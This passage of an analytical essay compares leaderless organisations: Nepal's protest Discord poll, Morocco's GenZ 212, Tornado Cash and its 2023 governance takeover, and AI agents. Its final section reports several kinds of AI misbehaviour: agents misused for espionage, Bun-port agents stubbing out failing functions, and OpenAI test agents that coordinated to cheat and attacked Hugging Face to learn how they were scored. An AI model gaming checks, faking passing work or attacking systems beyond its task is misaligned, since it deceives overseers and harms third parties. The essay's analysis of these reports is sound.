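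According to Newswav's *Sushila Karki*, the president, army chief General Ashok Raj Sigdel and representatives of the protesters had to agree on the appointment. The officials and the protesters probably needed each other. The generals had soldiers on the streets, but a prime minister they chose themselves would have looked like the product of a coup. The poll gave them a candidate with visible support and no party. The protesters could not put Karki in office without the president.

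The voters, the organisers and the army all accepted the same person, so it is impossible to tell whose preference would have prevailed in a disagreement. A vote for someone the generals disliked would have tested this. The nearest thing to a test came almost immediately after Karki took office, when a faction led by Gurung objected to her choice of ministers and demanded a new prime minister. "We will rip them out from where we put them," he said. Although the organisers had helped to install Karki, they could not remove her, and she stayed in office until the election.

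### The constitutional objection

Nepal's constitution makes the people sovereign but requires them to exercise that sovereignty through its provisions. Gupta, a lawyer in New Delhi, explains that Articles 76 and 77 require the president to choose a prime minister from the House of Representatives. Karki wasn't a member, and no article provides for a caretaker from outside the House or for an appointment by popular vote. In Gupta's view, the president's emergency powers don't justify the appointment either, because they assume a constitutional government already exists. The president then dissolved the House on Karki's advice, although the House had never approved her as prime minister.

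Gupta worries more about the precedent. If a mass protest followed by an online poll can override the constitution once, a future leader backed by a different crowd can claim the same right.

Supporters of the appointment reply that the lawful process had lost its legitimacy. Al Jazeera counts 14 governments since 2008, each led by one of three parties. Ashish Pradhan of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Khandekar and Kandel that the three men who had alternated as prime minister over the previous decade all faced serious corruption allegations, which investigators never properly pursued. Asking the same parties to choose Oli's successor a day after police killed protesters might have brought the crowds back.

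Gupta points to Sri Lanka, where protesters drove out the president in 2022 and parliament lawfully elected a successor. Nepal's House existed until 12 September and could have tried to do the same. Nobody knows whether the protesters would have accepted its choice. The argument about lost legitimacy is a much stronger case for an early election than for a poll of 7,700 unverified accounts, because only an election could show whom the rest of the country wanted.

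The courts did not rule on the appointment or the dissolution in time to affect them. In October 2025 the Supreme Court's Constitutional Bench refused to suspend either while it considered the case, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Court declines interim order on government formation and House dissolution case* (2025). Lawmakers from the Nepali Congress, one of the old governing parties, filed their own petition in December, and Ekantipur's *Congress to Supreme Court* (2025) covers their arguments. Setopati reports that the Speaker of the House also told the court the appointment was unconstitutional.

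Peoples' Review's *House dissolution hearing deferred* (2026) reports that the bench was due to hear 20 petitions about the dissolution on 20 May 2026 but did not sit that day. The court does not appear to have ruled since. The Kathmandu Post's *Chief Justice Sharma fails to form Constitutional Bench* (2026) reports that a dispute among the justices had kept the bench from forming since 7 October, with 246 petitions waiting. By then voters had elected a new House, so a ruling could clarify the law but could hardly restore the old House.

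Although Karki's appointment was irregular, her government still had to obey the courts in other matters. The courts reinstated an official whom the government had removed from the electricity authority and cancelled its recall of ambassadors, according to Asia News Network's *Nepal’s Sushila Karki government beset by court decisions* (2025).

### From the server to the cabinet

Karki had promised to stay no longer than six months and roughly kept her word. More than 800,000 new voters registered for the election of 5 March 2026, over two thirds of them from Generation Z, according to Chatham House's *Nepal’s general election will test the political power of Gen Z* (2026). Shah stood for the four-year-old Rastriya Swatantra Party (RSP) and beat Oli by almost 50,000 votes in the constituency Oli had won six times.

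The RSP won 125 directly elected seats and 57 under proportional representation, Newsday reports, for a total of 182 out of 275, two short of a two-thirds majority. Congress won 38 and Oli's party 25. On 27 March the president appointed Shah under Article 76(1), the ordinary procedure, according to The Telegraph India's *Rapper-turned-politician Balendra Shah takes oath as Nepal's youngest prime minister*. The doubts about the Discord poll don't apply to the present government, because millions of voters had the chance to reject it.

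Some people from the server now hold office. Gurung joined the RSP weeks before the election, won a seat and became home minister, UNB reports. He ordered Oli's arrest, then resigned on 22 April over questions about his investments, according to Reuters' *Second Nepali minister leaves month-old government* (2026).

One of those questions concerned Hami Nepal. A photograph showed the organisation honouring Deepak Bhatta as a donor, and media reports had linked Bhatta to insurance companies in which Gurung had invested. Pein pointed out in September 2025 that Hami Nepal's website didn't list its funders, so the people voting on its server could not have known who supported it. Gurung returned as home minister in June, and Mahabir Pun, who had been on the Discord shortlist, joined the cabinet at the same time, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Sudan Gurung returns as home minister, Pun appointed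 technology minister* (2026).

Shah was still prime minister in early December 2026. The Kathmandu Post's *Balendra Shah administration goes fast with ordinances* (2026) reports that his government had issued 13 ordinances in less than eight months. These take effect without a prior vote in parliament, though the government's majority is so large that it could presumably have passed most of them as ordinary laws. *The Balendra Shah government has a strong mandate* (2026), a column in The Kathmandu Post, also criticises the government for forced evictions and a lack of transparency.

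After the uprising, one party held the power that coalitions had previously shared. Voters chose this outcome and can reverse it at the next election, but power is more concentrated than it was under the government the protesters overthrew. On the uprising's first anniversary, one former protester told AFP that the political changes had been worth it. Another said there was no real accountability for the killings, and the activist Tanuja Paudel said that none of the movement's demands had been fully met.

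### Morocco's hidden administrators

Two weeks after Karki took office, young Moroccans began protesting about poor hospitals and schools while their country was building stadiums for the 2030 football World Cup. They organised on a Discord server that soon had more than 100,000 members. It was called GenZ 212, after Morocco's telephone code. Its administrators stayed anonymous, whereas Hami Nepal had a named leader who could meet the generals.

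Anonymity made the administrators harder to arrest or bribe but did little to protect the people who went out to protest. Security forces shot three people dead near Agadir on 1 October, and prosecutors charged more than 2,000 over the unrest. Moroccans in Europe could take part at less risk. The journalist Aboubakr Jamaï told Nieman Reports that the diaspora uses its freedom and money to challenge the regime from abroad.

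The movement asked King Mohammed VI to dismiss the government of Aziz Akhannouch, but he did not. Later in October the palace announced that the 2026 budget would give health and education about 140 billion dirhams (roughly $15 billion) and create more than 27,000 jobs in the two sectors. Spending on both had been rising before the protests, so only part of the package can count as a concession.

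Hidden leaders could apparently win money but not a change in who governed. They also had no good way to protect what they had won. The palace had announced a budget rather than signed an agreement. Anonymous administrators could not sit on a committee checking how ministries spent the money, or stand for parliament to defend the funding the following year.

Anonymity alone can't explain the two outcomes. Oli's government collapsed within two days, and the army then looked for someone to negotiate with. In Morocco the security forces stayed loyal to the king, who stood above the government that the protesters blamed. He could promise better hospitals without giving up any power, and could have done so even if every administrator had used a real name.

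### What fast movements lack

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci offers another explanation in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). She compares recent protests with the American civil rights movement, whose organisers spent months preparing the 1963 March on Washington. They learned to make decisions together and trust each other while arranging buses, food and a sound system. Social media lets a movement assemble a crowd of the same size in days, without that experience. When the government then makes an offer or changes its approach, the movement has no accepted way to decide on a response. Tufekci calls this a "tactical freeze".

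She also distinguishes three capacities a movement can have: changing what the public talks about, disrupting ordinary life, and winning elections and influencing institutions. Quick organising helps much more with the first two than with the third.

Nepal's movement had plenty of the first two. It made corruption the country's main topic of debate and brought down a government in less than 48 hours, though much of the disruption was arson and mob violence that some organisers had never wanted. The Discord poll is weaker evidence against Tufekci than it first seems. A movement only days old did make a collective decision and respond to the army, but it relied on Hami Nepal, which had ten years' experience of organising disaster relief, and the movement's members started to quarrel as soon as Karki named her ministers. Activity on the Discord server had slowed by 24 September.

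The Elcano Royal Institute predicted in 2025 that any new leader, however popular, would need a party with enough candidates to win a majority, and local organisers in rural areas. The Discord server produced neither. Shah and Gurung got both by joining the RSP, an existing party. Nepal therefore supports a slightly weaker version of Tufekci's argument, in which a fast movement can use another organisation's capacity instead of building its own, if a suitable one is willing to take it in. The drawback is that the organisation's leaders, rather than the movement, then decide which demands to pursue.

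Morocco fits her original argument more closely. GenZ 212 could fill streets in many cities at short notice, but there was no party its members trusted that it could join, and it had no representatives to send to one. Its main demand, a new government, depended entirely on the king.

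## Tornado Cash: software without an owner

Nepal's protesters voted on a server whose owner could have shut them out. The developers of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, tried to build something that nobody, including themselves, could shut down. They launched it in 2019 and gave up control of its central part in 2020. The United States sanctioned it in 2022, lost a court case over the sanctions in 2024 and lifted them in 2025. Meanwhile, American and Dutch prosecutors charged its developers.

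### Blockchains, smart contracts and votes by token

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many independent computers maintain together. They group new transactions into blocks and add each block to the chain of earlier ones, and anyone can read the whole chain. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the American appeals judge Don Willett compares it to a bank's ledger, except that it is public and permanent and no bank is in charge of it. Each user has an address, which works like an account number, and a secret key, which works like a password. As with Bitcoin, the ledger doesn't include names, but investigators can often trace payments to a person.

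Ethereum, the blockchain that Tornado Cash uses, also stores programs called smart contracts, which run automatically when somebody sends them a transaction. For example, a smart contract might transfer a digital ticket to anyone who pays the price in Ether, Ethereum's currency. Despite its name, a smart contract need not be an agreement between people. Its developers can keep the ability to change it, which makes it "mutable", or permanently give up that ability, which makes it "immutable".

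A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that governs itself through smart contracts. Members usually vote with tokens, which can be bought and sold, and each token normally carries one vote. The contract that counts the votes can also carry out the decision, for instance by paying money from a common fund. A DAO resembles a shareholders' meeting without a company. It may have no directors, employees or registered office, and its members may know each other only by their blockchain addresses.

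### How the pools hide a payment

Tornado Cash breaks the visible link between a sender and a recipient by mixing many people's money. A user who wants to hide 100 Ether sends it to a smart contract that accepts only deposits of exactly 100 Ether, because an unusual amount would be easy to recognise when withdrawn. The depositor keeps a secret code and later gives the contract a new address, along with a mathematical proof that they know the code for one of the deposits. The proof does not reveal which deposit is theirs. The contract pays out 100 Ether and records enough to stop anyone from using the same code twice.

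The protection depends on other users, so lawful users help to hide criminals whether they want to or not. If five people have each made one deposit, an observer with no other clues has a one-in-five chance of matching a withdrawal to the right person. Hiding a large theft requires many more deposits by other people. Suppose a thief has to hide 10,000 Ether, which takes 100 deposits. If other people have made 1,900 deposits in the same pool, 5% of the withdrawals will be the thief's. If they have made only 50, two thirds of the withdrawals will be the thief's, and investigators can treat nearly all of them as suspicious.

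Withdrawing creates another problem, because every Ethereum transaction has a fee and a new address has no money to pay it. Sending Ether there from the old address would reveal the connection between them. Operators called relayers solve this by paying the fee, then deducting it and their own charge from the withdrawal. In one of Willett's examples, the network fee is 1 Ether, the relayer's charge is 2 and the user receives 97. Relayers never have custody of the user's money, and using one is optional.

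At first, the developers could change the pools. In 2020 they held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, after which at least 20 contracts, including the pools, were immutable. They then announced a DAO and a token, TORN. To vote, holders must lock their tokens in a governance contract, and most holders have never done so. The DAO can start new projects and change some optional features, but it can't change the pools.

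| Part of Tornado Cash | Can anyone change it? | Who earns from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pools | No, since 2020 | Nobody |
| Relayers | Yes, outside operators run them | The operators |
| Register of relayers | Yes | Holders who have locked their TORN |

### Sanctions on a program

The U.S. Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, put Tornado Cash on its blacklist on 8 August 2022. The department's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) reports that criminals had used the service to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a hacking group sponsored by North Korea. The Treasury also blamed Tornado Cash for repeatedly failing to impose effective controls against laundering. Americans could no longer deal with it or donate to it without a licence.

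OFAC had sanctioned another mixer, Blender.io, three months before Tornado Cash. But according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022), Tornado Cash was the first software protocol OFAC had listed that was not an entity. In November 2022 OFAC replaced the listing with one that described Tornado Cash as an entity organised through its DAO and included 53 Ethereum addresses. OFAC claimed that the Lazarus Group had used the software, but not that North Korea owned or controlled it.

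The Treasury's $7 billion figure is probably too high, and may include most or all of the money that passed through the service. A Dutch court later convicted one developer of laundering $2.2 billion, and American prosecutors accuse another of helping to conceal over $1 billion. These cases cover different conduct and need stronger proof than a press release does. Still, Willett cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of the money sent to all mixers in 2022 was tied to laundering. A quarter of $7 billion would be $1.75 billion, much closer to the figures in the criminal cases.

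The sanctions could not stop the pools from working, so anyone with an internet connection could still use them, including the North Korean hackers, who were already under American sanctions. Law-abiding Americans had much more reason than the hackers to stay away. One plaintiff in the later lawsuit, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would target him. Another, Kevin Vitale, used it after someone connected his cryptocurrency activity to his home address.

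Driving away such users could still have hurt the criminals. In the earlier example, if the sanctions cut other people's deposits from 1,900 to 300, the thief's share of withdrawals would rise from 5% to 25%. This would make the stolen money easier to trace, although the program would work as before. But the sanctions would also harm people who had done nothing wrong. Some could even become liable by accident, because anyone could send them money through Tornado Cash and a recipient on a blockchain cannot refuse a transfer.

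### Can anyone own the code?

Almeida, Vitale and four other users sued the Treasury. They lost in the district court but won on 26 November 2024 before the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose territory includes Texas. The case depended on whether the pools were "property", because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Judge Willett, writing for a panel of three, concluded from dictionaries and Supreme Court decisions that property must be something a person can own. Owners can normally control a thing and exclude others from it. Nobody can change or remove the pools or stop anyone from using them, so in his view they aren't property and OFAC had no authority to block them.

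The Treasury replied that its regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". Willett answered that every item on the regulations' list was something a person could own, and that the pools were neither contracts nor services. The Treasury also compared the pools to patents, arguing that Tornado Cash profited from them. Willett found no evidence that it did. Some relayers and TORN holders earned fees, but the fees came through the mutable register of relayers rather than the pools.

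The ruling is narrow. The court did not decide whether the government can sanction a DAO as a person or entity, because its finding about property settled the case. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* observes that many DAOs keep some control over their networks, and the court's reasoning would not seem to protect those. Willett called OFAC's concerns about laundering "undeniably legitimate" and suggested that Congress might update the law.

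The decision also gives developers a reason to give up control of their software. If they keep the power to repair a program or shut out thieves, it remains open to sanctions, and giving up that power may protect it. The court could hardly have avoided this by stretching a law written in 1977. But if other courts follow the ruling, the design least exposed to sanctions may be one that leaves nobody able to limit the harm the software does.

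OFAC lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. The service remains in use. *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (Barrington, 2026) reported in November that the thief had begun sending tens of millions of dollars through Tornado Cash after two months of inactivity.

### The developers on trial

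Criminal liability depends on what particular people did, rather than on whether anyone could own the pools, which was the issue under sanctions law. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, a Russian developer living in Amsterdam, in August 2022. In May 2024 a court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. The judge called Tornado Cash "a tool intended for criminals". Crypto Valley Journal reported in spring 2026 that his lawyer was considering how to use the Fifth Circuit's ruling in an appeal.

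American prosecutors charged two other founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in August 2023. OFAC sanctioned Semenov personally on 23 August, according to Willkie's *US designates one of the co-founders of Tornado Cash* (2023). Storm's trial in New York lasted four weeks. In August 2025 the jury convicted him of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the other two charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade sanctions, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*.

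Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him on all counts, arguing that the evidence was too weak for any reasonable jury to convict. She heard arguments on 9 April 2026 but did not rule. Prosecutors had asked to retry the two undecided charges between 5 and 12 October, and she was also considering dates late in the year. It's unclear whether the retrial went ahead. After the hearing, Storm was free on $2 million bail and was still contesting his one conviction.

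The American government has been inconsistent. After the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said that writing code without bad intent is not a crime, and that the department would not approve new charges where software is truly decentralised and only automates transactions between users. Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet* reports that in March 2026 the Treasury acknowledged to Congress that people can use mixers legitimately to protect their financial privacy. The New York prosecutors continued their case anyway. In February 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill to protect developers from criminal prosecution.

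### A tool or a business?

Storm argues that he made a lawful tool and criminals misused it. His lawyers cite the Supreme Court case *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* to argue that knowing about misuse does not prove an intention to help. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, warned that upholding his conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer whose code is later misused". Sixty-six organisations, many of them cryptocurrency businesses with an interest in the outcome, asked the Trump administration to drop the case.

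The prosecutors reply that Storm did much more than write a program. They say he deployed, maintained and updated Tornado Cash and collected millions in fees while he knew that sanctioned hackers were using it. They argue that he was therefore running a financial business and should have met the obligations of one. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that one prosecutor also implied that people whose funds were mixed with criminal money might be liable. That would make nearly every lawful user a suspect, and the prosecutors don't need that claim to make their case against Storm.

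Failla asked the prosecutor Ban Arad whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime, and he said no. She then asked whether maintaining it was, and he suggested that it could be. "You were better off before you started talking," she replied. The distinction is a problem because most useful software needs maintenance, so a rule that protects only authors who abandon their work would protect few people.

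The tool argument is strong for the pools after 2020, because Storm could not have blocked withdrawals from them and hackers could withdraw without his help. It is much weaker for the parts that people could still change. If the developers controlled the website through which ordinary users reached the pools, or the rules for relayers, they could have screened some customers there. Skilled hackers could have avoided the screening by using the pools directly, but this would have been less convenient and would probably have left them fewer other users to hide among. How much Storm controlled, and how much he earned from it, should therefore matter more than whether the whole project counts as "decentralised".

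The Fifth Circuit's decision doesn't prove either side's case. A person can commit a crime using something that nobody owns, and a court can find that the pools aren't property without deciding whether the people involved with them ran a business.

### The takeover of May 2023

The DAO was supposed to transfer authority from the developers to TORN holders. On 20 May 2023 an unknown person took over the DAO. The pseudonymous security researcher samczsun, then at the investment firm Paradigm, published an analysis of how it happened.

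A proposal to the Tornado Cash DAO was a small program, which the governance contract ran with full authority if holders approved it. The attacker claimed that a new proposal used the same logic as one that had already passed, but it contained an extra function that allowed the attacker to delete the program and put a different one at the same address. After holders voted in favour, the attacker replaced the program. The governance contract identified the proposal by its address, so it ran the replacement.

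The new program gave the attacker 1.2 million votes. All other holders together had about 700,000 legitimate votes, so the attacker controlled about 63% of the total and could pass anything, including the withdrawal of other people's locked tokens from the governance contract. The attacker could not control the pools, because even a unanimous DAO had no power over them. The attacker took and sold some of the locked tokens, and TORN's price fell by more than a third.

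The attacker soon submitted another proposal, which removed the false votes. It passed within a week and returned control to the holders, though they did not recover the tokens that the attacker had sold. Nobody else knows why the attacker did this. The attacker may have wanted the price to recover before selling more, or may have taken control partly to prove that it was possible. The holders had only 700,000 votes, too few to force a reversal, so they depended on the attacker to return control.

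The voters could read the code, but checking it properly takes time and skill. Suppose a bad proposal would cost all holders together 5 million and a careful audit costs 20,000. A holder with 0.1% of the tokens would lose only 5,000, so paying for the audit alone makes no sense, even though it would be cheap for the group. A holder with 1% would lose 50,000 and might pay. This is Olson's problem of collective action again, and it gives small holders a reason to trust the proposal's description or follow larger holders even when the code is public.

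### How concentrated the votes are

Votes are rarely stolen, but researchers have found that a few holders can often control a DAO without breaking any rule. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, *Blockchain: Research and Applications*, 2024) covers three of the best-known DAOs: the lending service Compound, the exchange Uniswap, and ENS, which assigns readable names to Ethereum addresses. The researchers collected data on all token holders, proposals and votes, and on the delegates to whom holders can lend their votes. In all three DAOs, a small number of addresses held most of the voting power.

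A common measure of this concentration is the smallest number of voters who together have a majority. In an invented DAO with a thousand members, the six largest voters might each hold 9% of the votes. Together they would have 54%, so the measure would be six. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023), a peer-reviewed workshop paper by Feichtinger and three colleagues, covers 21 DAOs of different sizes and purposes. In most of them, fewer than ten voters could form a majority. The paper also reports a remarkable amount of pointless voting, as well as hidden costs of governing through a blockchain.

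An address doesn't always correspond to one person. One person may hold several, in which case control is more concentrated than it looks. An exchange may keep tokens belonging to thousands of customers at a single address, and if it doesn't vote with them, control is less concentrated than it looks. Delegates are even harder to classify, because their votes belong to other people who can take them back.

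Fritsch and colleagues found, however, that the largest voters rarely overturned a decision by voting differently from the smaller ones. The largest voters may mostly want the same things as everybody else, the threat of losing members may restrain them, or proposals they dislike may seldom reach a vote. Voting records are not enough to tell these explanations apart, because an idea dropped after a private conversation leaves no trace on the blockchain.

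Shaw and Hill found small ruling groups on wikis too, but nobody there could buy a colleague's position. Companies also give larger shareholders more votes, so concentrated voting power alone does not make DAOs worse than ordinary firms. But company law typically places duties on directors and gives small shareholders a way to enforce them, while a DAO token holder may not know whom to sue.

### Where control gathers

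Other services also claim to have nobody in charge. On 29 October 2026 hackers stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The United States blamed North Korea, which denied it. The FBI soon asked cryptocurrency services to block the thieves' addresses, and named the operators of THORChain, a service for swapping one cryptocurrency for another. THORChain kept processing the transactions. By late November more than $600 million of the stolen money had passed through it, though some may have passed through more than once, according to Howcroft, in *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul*.

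THORChain's co-founder Chad Barraford says it cannot censor individual transactions. A network of 111 computers runs it, but the number of people behind those computers is not public. In *The shadowy crypto services helping the Binance hackers launder stolen billions*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, the investigator Nick Carlsen says services like this "cloak themselves in the decentralized terminology" but are highly centralised. Investors in a lending scheme built on THORChain have sued its two founders, alleging they had a master key that could override the system. Barraford denies the claims. His co-founder, John-Paul Thorbjornsen, says developers have since removed the key.

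The operators also earn money from the thieves' business. The analysis firm TRM Labs estimates that THORChain took as much as $1 million in fees on the Binance funds. THORChain's operators earned at least $12 million after a $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025. These fees make it harder to describe the service as a tool that nobody runs, though they don't prove that the operators can identify and stop a particular transaction.

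A person can control a service without profiting much from it. Wasabi Wallet, another service that launderers used after the Binance theft, lets people combine bitcoin payments so that outsiders cannot see who paid whom. Each combined payment needs a coordinator to assemble it. One American developer, known as Kruw, handles more than 99% of them and earns very little from it. He told an audience in 2024 that he was motivated by libertarian belief. Prosecutors who looked only for profit would overlook him, although he seems to have more control over Wasabi's mixing than any single voter has over a typical DAO.

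Companies that openly control their products had more effect on the stolen money in a few hours than the FBI's appeal to THORChain had in almost a month. The issuers of some of the stolen tokens, including Tether and Circle, froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. They could do so because they had kept the power to block individual addresses, which makes them chokepoints in Farrell and Newman's sense.

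Tornado Cash shows that a group can provide a financial service without a firm in Coase's sense, with no employees serving customers and no office for the police to close. But only the pools, the simplest part of the service, run without anyone making decisions, because they always do the same thing. Developers, operators and large token holders still have to keep the website working, run the relayers and decide what the DAO will change.

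A company would normally put its name to all of this and answer for it in court. Tornado Cash has divided the work among people whose legal responsibilities are much less certain, and the state has had more success against the people it could identify than against the code. The pools' immutability is also a risk for honest users, because no developer, court or majority of token holders can repair a serious fault in them. Anyone who wanted to fix the problem could only write new pools and persuade people to move their money.

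## AI agents: one operator with the labour of many

The Tornado Cash pools can run without staff, but work that changes from hour to hour, such as writing a program or searching a stolen database, used to need people. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues such tasks over many steps, using tools like a browser or a code editor. One operator can run dozens of agents at once and so do the work of a group alone.

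### What an operator no longer needs

The groups in the earlier cases spent much of their effort on their own members. Conti had to recruit and pay its staff, and drug sellers needed ratings and escrow before strangers would deal with them. An operator with agents doesn't have to recruit, persuade or pay helpers, and has no partner who might steal the money. In Coase's terms, the operator can direct work as a firm does, but without hiring anyone.

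Using agents also reduces the number of people who could inform on the plan. Suppose each member of a conspiracy independently has a 1% chance of going to the police or leaking its messages. With *n* members, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. That is about 56% for a gang of 81, the number of people that Conti's manager mango listed, and about 3% for three people with agents.

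Some risk of exposure remains, because most operators rent their agents from a company that can see how its customers use them. The company keeps records and could report the plan, as could any of the 78 people the agents replaced. If it has a 30% chance of noticing the plan and reporting it, the total chance of exposure for the three conspirators rises to about 32%. They could avoid the risk from the company by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers.

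The operator still needs computing power and access to a capable model, and still has to supervise the agents and deal with their mistakes. Three episodes from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much money and effort this takes.

### GTG-1002: spies with an AI workforce

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, detected an espionage operation in mid-September 2025 and described it in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic calls the group responsible GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The group stole data and apparently handed its continuing access to other teams.

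Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes.

If people's time is what limits an operation, a team that does only 20% of the work itself can accomplish five times as much as before, and a team that does 10% can accomplish ten times as much. The two timed examples imply a much larger gain, with 18 to 30 hours of agent work for each hour of human work. But they probably leave out the time people spent setting up the system, choosing targets and checking results, so the overall estimate is the better guide. Anthropic doesn't say how many people took part,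 so it's impossible to know how many the agents replaced.

Some outside security researchers doubted the account when it appeared. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that would let others check its findings or its attribution to China. It also did not define "tactical work", so the 80 to 90% could refer to commands, hours or decisions. Anthropic treats request rates of several per second as proof that the AI was working by itself, but they are evidence of automation rather than good judgement, since ordinary scanning software has long sent requests faster than any person could. The company's interests are mixed, because it recommends AI to defenders in the report but also admits that spies used its product.

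Anthropic could detect the campaign because the spies depended on its service, much as Microsoft could tell Jaguar Land Rover who had attacked it. Anthropic could also shut the spies out, and it banned their accounts over the following ten days. A private company therefore had both powers that Farrell and Newman describe, surveillance and denial of access, though it apparently blocked the spies only after some of the intrusions had succeeded.

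A state was reportedly behind GTG-1002, so it is not an example of an independent group gaining the power of a state. Anthropic argues that groups with less money and experience could now attempt something similar, since the spies relied mostly on freely available hacking tools. That is plausible for the break-ins, but an independent group would then have to sell the stolen secrets or extort the victim, whereas a government can use them directly. Conti's experience in Costa Rica suggests that collecting money can be harder than causing damage.

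### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

The software engineer Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, with the backing of an AI company but not of a state. The work took 11 days in May 2026. He was the only engineer supervising it, and about 64 copies of Claude were running at once at the busiest point.

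Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a version of its Claude Fable 5 model that was not yet public. He also wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had run on the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) checked this independently and found an unreleased version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code. This supports the claim that the new code works well enough to use, but it doesn't confirm how much labour or money it took.

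Sumner spent about three hours discussing translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code, two others looked for faults and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the writer's reasoning. Companies also separate writing from review, because people tend to favour their own work.

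The copies still needed a manager. About two minutes into the full run, they began undoing one another's changes because they were working on the same files. Later, when Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced the functions that failed with empty placeholders. He usually fixed such problems by changing the instructions rather than the code, and he monitored the work on most of the 11 days. The finished version passed all of Bun's existing tests, but users and developers have since found 19 new faults, which the team has fixed.

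The Bun port was unusually suitable for agents, and it met Benkler's conditions for peer production. The work divided into files that agents could handle separately, and more than a million automatic checks showed whether the pieces worked together. The old program also defined the right answer almost exactly. A political campaign or a government ministry has nothing comparable, so the port is weak evidence about how well agents would do there.

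Sumner puts the agents' cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and thinks that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Three engineers would have cost $600,000 at an assumed $200,000 each, but only about $65,000 at Conti's average pay of about $1,800 a month. A gang with access to cheap programmers would therefore not have saved money by using agents in May 2026. It would, however, have finished the work in 11 days instead of a year, with fewer people who could talk about it.

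That comparison may soon be out of date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, the Bun port would cost about $41,000 after one year and $10,000 after two. The same fall would have a sudden effect in the first section's example, where a thousand people would each gain 1,000 from a joint action that costs 5,000. After one year the action would cost 1,250, still more than any one of them would gain by paying for it alone. After two years it would cost about 310, and any one of them could act for all the others.

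However, a fixed task is a favourable case. Genewein and colleagues point out that in contests such as cyber-defence, cheaper AI gives both sides a reason to use much more of it. An attacker may then have to spend as much as before to beat a defender who uses better agents.

A low price also doesn't help an operator who can't get access to the model. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that when he met Sumner in San Francisco, US export controls had made Fable unavailable. An operator who has organised the work around one model may have no equally good substitute if they lose access to it, whereas an employer can replace a programmer who leaves.

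### The attack on Hugging Face

People chose the goal and approved the main steps in both the spying campaign and the Bun port. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing organised themselves without such direction. Some attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant each to work alone. Many of the tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. On 8 July some agents began writing to one another on an improvised message board, at first to ask for help and soon to find ways of cheating. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the events up to 13 July with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports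 that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that most of them attacked Hugging Face to find out how the test was scored. They gained access to several private database records and code repositories and used the board to share what they found. Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on 13 July.

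Several agents soon became leaders without being appointed. The agent that started the main board handed its notes to one of them, a newcomer, because it had the same task and a much larger computing budget. While the newcomer was active, it sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that could be traced back to it. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face. A larger budget seems to have mattered more here than friendship, which was Freeman's explanation for unofficial hierarchies, because an agent with a larger budget could keep working after others had to stop.

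The agents also developed rules. A shared resource could have an "owner", and an agent could post "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop the others from changing something. These rules did not always work well. For example, one agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived. After another agent accidentally posted under the wrong name, at least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures, as drug sellers had done when Silk Road closed. They sent 429 signed messages in the period METR studied, though at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

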